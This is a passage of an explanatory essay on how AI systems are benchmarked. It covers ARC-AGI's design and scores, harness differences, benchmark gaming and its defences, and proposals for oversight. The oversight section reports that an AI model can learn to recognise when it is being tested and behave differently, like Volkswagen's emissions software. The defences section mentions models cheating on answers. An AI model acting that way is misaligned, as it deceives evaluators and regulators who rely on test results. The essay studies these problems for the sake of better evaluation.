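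A buyer can distrust a ranking and still use it as a starting point. If 30 models are available, the buyer can fairly safely use a leaderboard to rule out the bottom 20, then try the rest on 50 of their own tasks. They will probably learn more from that than from the order of the top three. Seven of the eight researchers wanted leaderboards to show costs, and some asked for confidence intervals, which would make it easier to decide which models to rule out.

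### Which conclusions a score supports

Suppose a new model scores 80% on a coding benchmark, a rival scores 60%, and the developer's model from last year scored 40%, all on the same test under the same conditions. The scores best support a ranking of the models on tasks like these, with the new model ahead of the rival. A buyer can be less sure that the new model's code is also easier to maintain.

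The trend is almost as well supported. The developer's models have improved a lot at this kind of task in a year, though some of the gain may come from practice with the format. If several benchmarks with different formats show similar growth, practice is a less likely explanation. But even steady growth on all of them wouldn't show that the models had become more useful at work at the same rate.

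The new model's level of ability is much less certain. To conclude that it can do 80% of a programmer's work, someone would first need to sample the work itself and have the people who use the results judge them.

A high score is weakest as evidence of general intelligence. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, explains why exams that work for people can fail for machines. When a student passes, we assume that they haven't memorised a vast amount of text related to the questions and that they could answer similar questions worded differently, but neither assumption is safe for a language model.

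One of her examples is a test of whether GPT-4 understood other people's beliefs. In one question, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-4 correctly predicted that Sam would believe it contained chocolate, and it solved nearly all 40 questions in the set. Other researchers then varied the questions systematically and concluded that the model was relying on shallow rules of thumb.

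GPT-4 is long out of date, so its failures are not evidence about current models. But Mitchell's argument applies to any system trained on more text than its examiners can check. OpenAI's proofs resolve the worry about memorised answers for one model in one subject. Researchers can find out how far that model's ability extends to other subjects only by testing it in them.

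## Measures designed to be harder to game

We can assume that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a machine's developer may have built it only to play chess. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a machine as much skill as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A test of intelligence therefore has to account for how a machine acquired its skill.

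### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Besides the skill itself, his definition has four parts:

- Scope: the range of tasks on which we judge the system.
- Generalisation difficulty: how far the test departs from anything the system has met before.
- Priors: what the system knew before it started learning, including anything its developer wrote into it.
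- Experience: how much practice it has had.

A system gets more credit for a skill that requires harder generalisation, and less if it needed more priors or experience to acquire it.

Suppose someone invents a card game, and two programs each win 70% of their games against the same opponents. Program A played ten million practice games, while program B read the rules and played 50. Both would get the same benchmark score. By Chollet's definition, B is more intelligent, unless its developer also wrote a winning strategy into it, which would count as a prior. We could test for the difference by changing a rule so that the lowest card wins, then counting how many games each program needs to get back to 70%.

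Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is the end goal, as it is for someone who only wants to win at a particular game.

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent by the reward it earns, while Chollet's also counts the prior knowledge and experience the agent needed to learn. Both rely on the mathematics of program length, so nobody can calculate either exactly. Chollet's measure is also hard to apply to language models in practice, because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. To avoid having to measure prior knowledge and experience, Chollet designed a test intended to keep both low for all test-takers.

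### From puzzles to games

That test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, the second grid might be a copy of the first with the largest shape filled in. The tasks draw only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

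People take about 30 seconds per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98%. The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Five years later, a tiny network called CompressARC also solved 20%, on a different set of the puzzles, after training only on the puzzle it was solving. CompressARC gets more credit under Chollet's definition because it had far weaker priors, although the two results would rank equally on a leaderboard.

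Making language models bigger raised their scores only a little. Scores rose much more in 2024, when contestants began training their models further on each puzzle's examples during the test, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned at length before answering.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve every one.

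ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The player has to find the clues, which were all visible at once in the puzzles. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure that no level except the tutorial at the start could be passed by luck.

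An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If people need 20 actions for a level and an agent takes 40, the agent gets (20/40)², or a quarter, of the credit. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as people gets 1%. A very low score can therefore come from completing levels inefficiently as well as from failing them.

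The table uses the best-documented results. The 2020 and 2024 figures come from the ARC-AGI-3 paper, and the 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025). The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December 2026 scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Test | System | Score | Reported cost |
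|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | About 20% | Not given |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest result | 53.5% | Not given |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 a task |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | About $30 a task |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, Fields Model | 91.25% | Not given |
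| May 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not given |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not given |

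People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the score counts only moves, so a model can reason between them for any length of time without penalty. The designers meant each game to take a person about 20 minutes. Astra's run on the standard harness cost about $475 for each of the set's 55 games, so it was more efficient than people in moves but not in spending. The score also doesn't account for how much a model had practiced on similar games before the test, and practice is half of what Chollet wanted to control for.

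### One test, two harnesses

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol on the public games with those two features turned on. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

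The choice of harness also changes the gap between models' scores. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 70.3% to 49.8% on the standard harness, but by only 100% to 97.5% when each used its own provider's harness. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if companies report the settings and the cost (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). His position is reasonable, and the provider's harness is also closer to what a customer can buy.

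### Did ARC become a target?

By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting ARC scores when they released models. That December, the company Poetiq scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than $8 a task. The Decoder criticized the optimization behind such scores in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

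ARC's makers largely accept it. While checking Gemini 3, they noticed that the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material.

Keeping a benchmark's official questions secret doesn't stop developers from training for it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, the model will have practised on puzzles at least roughly similar to most of the hidden ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to the first two versions of its ARC-AGI benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally", but can't tell how much it raised the scores.

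The makers defend the benchmark by arguing that its puzzles still detected the arrival of reasoning models, and that a benchmark has to keep changing as the technology does. They keep looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more such tasks.

Models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but this drop doesn't settle how much of the earlier progress was real. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and memory, and the designers looked for tasks that current models would fail. Sol's results show that part of the problem was a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. A better check would use new ARC-AGI-2-style puzzles with an unfamiliar colour code and layout.

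The 2026 contest offers stronger evidence. Entries ran offline on hidden tasks, so they couldn't look anything up. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3's games. Its agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. Frieder trained one version on records of earlier runs, so it had practised the format, but it still had to learn each new game during the test.

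ARC became a target, and its scores probably overstate how well models handle problems unlike those they were trained on. But the best systems can solve new puzzles and games of this kind, which hardly any system could do in 2023. ARC-AGI-2 no longer separates the top entries well, and the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### What technical defences can and can't stop

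ARC's contest combines several defences against gaming, and most of them are available to any benchmark.

| Defence | What it blocks | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Memorised answers | Practice on similar questions | Outsiders can't spot faulty questions |
| Continually renewed questions | Answers that have leaked | Practice on the format | Constant writing and testing |
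| Isolated grader | Tampering with marks or reading the answer key | Checks that accept bad answers | Engineering work and less realistic conditions |
| Limits on submissions | Climbing a leaderboard by trial and error | One team with many accounts | Slower feedback for honest researchers |
| Human review | Answers that pass a check but are useless | Work that only looks good | Money, time and disagreements |

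A commercial model usually runs on its company's own servers, so test questions are hard to hide from the company. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for official tests, and 55 used only for contest entries. Contest entries must run offline, which protects the last set well but excludes the strongest commercial models. Frieder had to compress an open model heavily to fit it on the permitted hardware. The best-protected scores therefore come from systems that few customers use.

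Replacing a test's questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose one model scores 70% on a spring test and another scores 74% on the autumn version. If an unchanged older model scores 60% on the spring test and 66% on the autumn one, the autumn questions were probably about six points easier, and the spring model is probably better. Testers can make this correction only if they keep running old models, which costs money and depends on developers keeping those models available.

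An isolated grader runs where the system being tested can't reach it. Isolation would have stopped many of the Berkeley team's exploits, but not the one that worked because a checker didn't evaluate the answer's content.

Limits on submissions are easy to impose and fairly effective. The two 2026 ARC contests drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, or about 12 each. Blum and Hardt gained 11 points on a 4,000-question leaderboard by submitting 1,000 random answer lists. With 12 lists, they would have gained about one point. Their Ladder mechanism restricts feedback instead of the number of entries.

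Chollet notes that researchers rarely use human review because it is expensive, subjective and impossible to automate. Reviewing a sample costs much less than reviewing every answer. If a model cheated on 10% of its answers, a reviewer who checks 50 at random and recognises cheating on sight has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one case. If it cheated on 1%, the chance falls to 39%, so finding no cheating in a small sample doesn't rule out rare exploits.

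None of these defences stops a developer from practising on similar tasks. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) accept that hidden and frequently renewed tests are necessary, but call them a "first-order solution to a second-order problem". Several researchers have concluded that we should change what we measure.

### Profiles of separate abilities

Some researchers suggest reporting abilities separately. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a profile of cognitive abilities in October 2025, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in 2026. Psychologists have long described people this way. The leading theory of human abilities, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already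 learned.

Suppose model A scores 90 for knowledge and 10 for remembering what a user said last week, while model B scores 50 for both. Their averages are the same, but someone who wants a long-term assistant should choose B. When results are reported as a profile of separate scores, a developer who wants to look good also has to improve the model's weak areas, and can't make up for them with another record score in coding.

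A profile could still be gamed, because a developer can train a model for ten tests as well as for one. It also depends on each test measuring the ability it is labelled with. Desai and colleagues found that tests of supposedly different abilities often ranked models alike, so ten scores may provide much less information than their number suggests.

If the abilities really are separate, their scores usually won't give an overall ranking. Without choosing weights, we can call one model better overall only if it is at least as good at everything. For two equally good models whose results on ten abilities are independent, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Picking a winner therefore usually requires adding up the scores, which again means choosing weights.

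### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring how widely and reliably a model performs instead of measuring its intelligence. They think intelligence tests for AI mix up three assumptions: that a system should do well at many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and that one underlying trait explains success. They would keep only the first, which they call generality.

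In one thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tunes the robot for a fixed test of handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but no such quality can meet their conflicting demands. The third improves average performance across the three sports and succeeds. The comparison is a little unfair because the third engineer knew that polo was coming, whereas nobody has a full list of what people will ask a language model to do.

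Dhar and colleagues don't rely on the average alone, since two models with the same average can fail in different places. Let ψ(h) be a model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let m be the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. They define the spread S by

S² = ∫ (h − m)² × ψ(h) dh

and generality as 1/S. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Model A solves everything below 5 and nothing above it, while model B solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but A's generality is about 0.31 and B's is 0.15. This makes some sense, because we know in advance which tasks to trust A with.

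Generality would be a bad target, though, because a developer could raise it by making a model fail at anything hard. A model that solves only the tasks with difficulty below 1 has a generality of about 3.5, eleven times A's. Generality is therefore useful only when reported with the average.

An average score is probably harder to game if testers keep drawing fresh tasks at random from work that people want done, because the easiest way to raise the score is then to get better at that work. But a law firm and a games studio want different work done, so each would need its own sample of tasks and might rank the same systems differently.

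Dhar and colleagues also argue that ARC is a poor guide to usefulness, because models that do better on it don't always do better on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a popularity vote. This is weak evidence against ARC, since LMArena has many problems of its own.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects any single scale of intelligence. It treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible one will give a very different figure.

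Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. An image classifier might recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics often treat such errors as proof that a system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

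So a single result, such as an odd failure or a high score on an IQ test, is poor evidence about a system's general ability.

This also counts against Chollet's sign that AGI has arrived. If a machine's weak spots differ from ours, people may keep finding tasks that are easy for them and hard for it, even after it surpasses them at nearly everything else. The search is hard to game because there is no fixed set of questions to practise on. But it measures how fully AI's strengths cover ours, which isn't quite the same as how intelligent AI is.

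Nobody can game the strange-intelligence view, because it gives no score. But under this view, we can't say that one system is more intelligent than another unless it is better at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information if abilities are only weakly correlated. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that the correlations are fairly strong among today's models, so a single number summarises them better than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument implies. That number could become a worse summary if developers start to specialise.

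### Oversight by inquiry

Regulators can't do without a measure so easily, because they have to decide which systems need extra checks. In an August 2026 article, Gasser and colleagues say they think regulators are wrong to treat a test as something outside the system it measures. They compare AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's software recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They add that an AI model can learn to do this without anyone telling it to.

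They want regulators to spend less effort on hitting fixed numbers and more on asking whether the numbers are still meaningful. Every major evaluation would expire on a set date unless someone showed that it still measured what it was meant to measure. Several evaluators with different incentives would check it for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the top, leading systems that all score alike, or benchmark gains without matching gains in real use. When a test failed, they would study why before replacing it.

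Gasser and colleagues' best example is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror had the wrong shape by about two microns. The mirror passed its tests because the testing equipment was miscalibrated and nobody made an effective independent check. A more demanding test on the same equipment would not have caught the error.

They overstate the problem when they say that every metric inevitably decays. The models' ranking on ImageNet stayed almost the same through years of competition. They also write that benchmarks become "direct inputs" to what a model is trained to maximise, which can't be true of questions the developer has never seen. But their remedy depends only on the weaker claim that a test may decay without anyone noticing, and the history of SWE-bench Verified supports that.

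Their proposal would probably hold up better than a fixed score, because a developer can't train a model on questions reviewers haven't thought of. But companies could still lobby over who sits on a review panel, or learn what persuades it, just as they learned what visitors to Chatbot Arena like. Gasser and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they want regulators to assume that monitoring itself may decay.

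Regulators would also give up some comparability and certainty. If a test expires every two years, a 2026 score and a 2029 score may be hard to compare. Under an open inquiry, a company couldn't know in advance whether its next model will face extra duties, as it can with a fixed threshold. An expiry date is the easiest part of the proposal to adopt, because a regulator could keep a fixed threshold for the life of each test and run the old and new tests side by side for a few months before switching.
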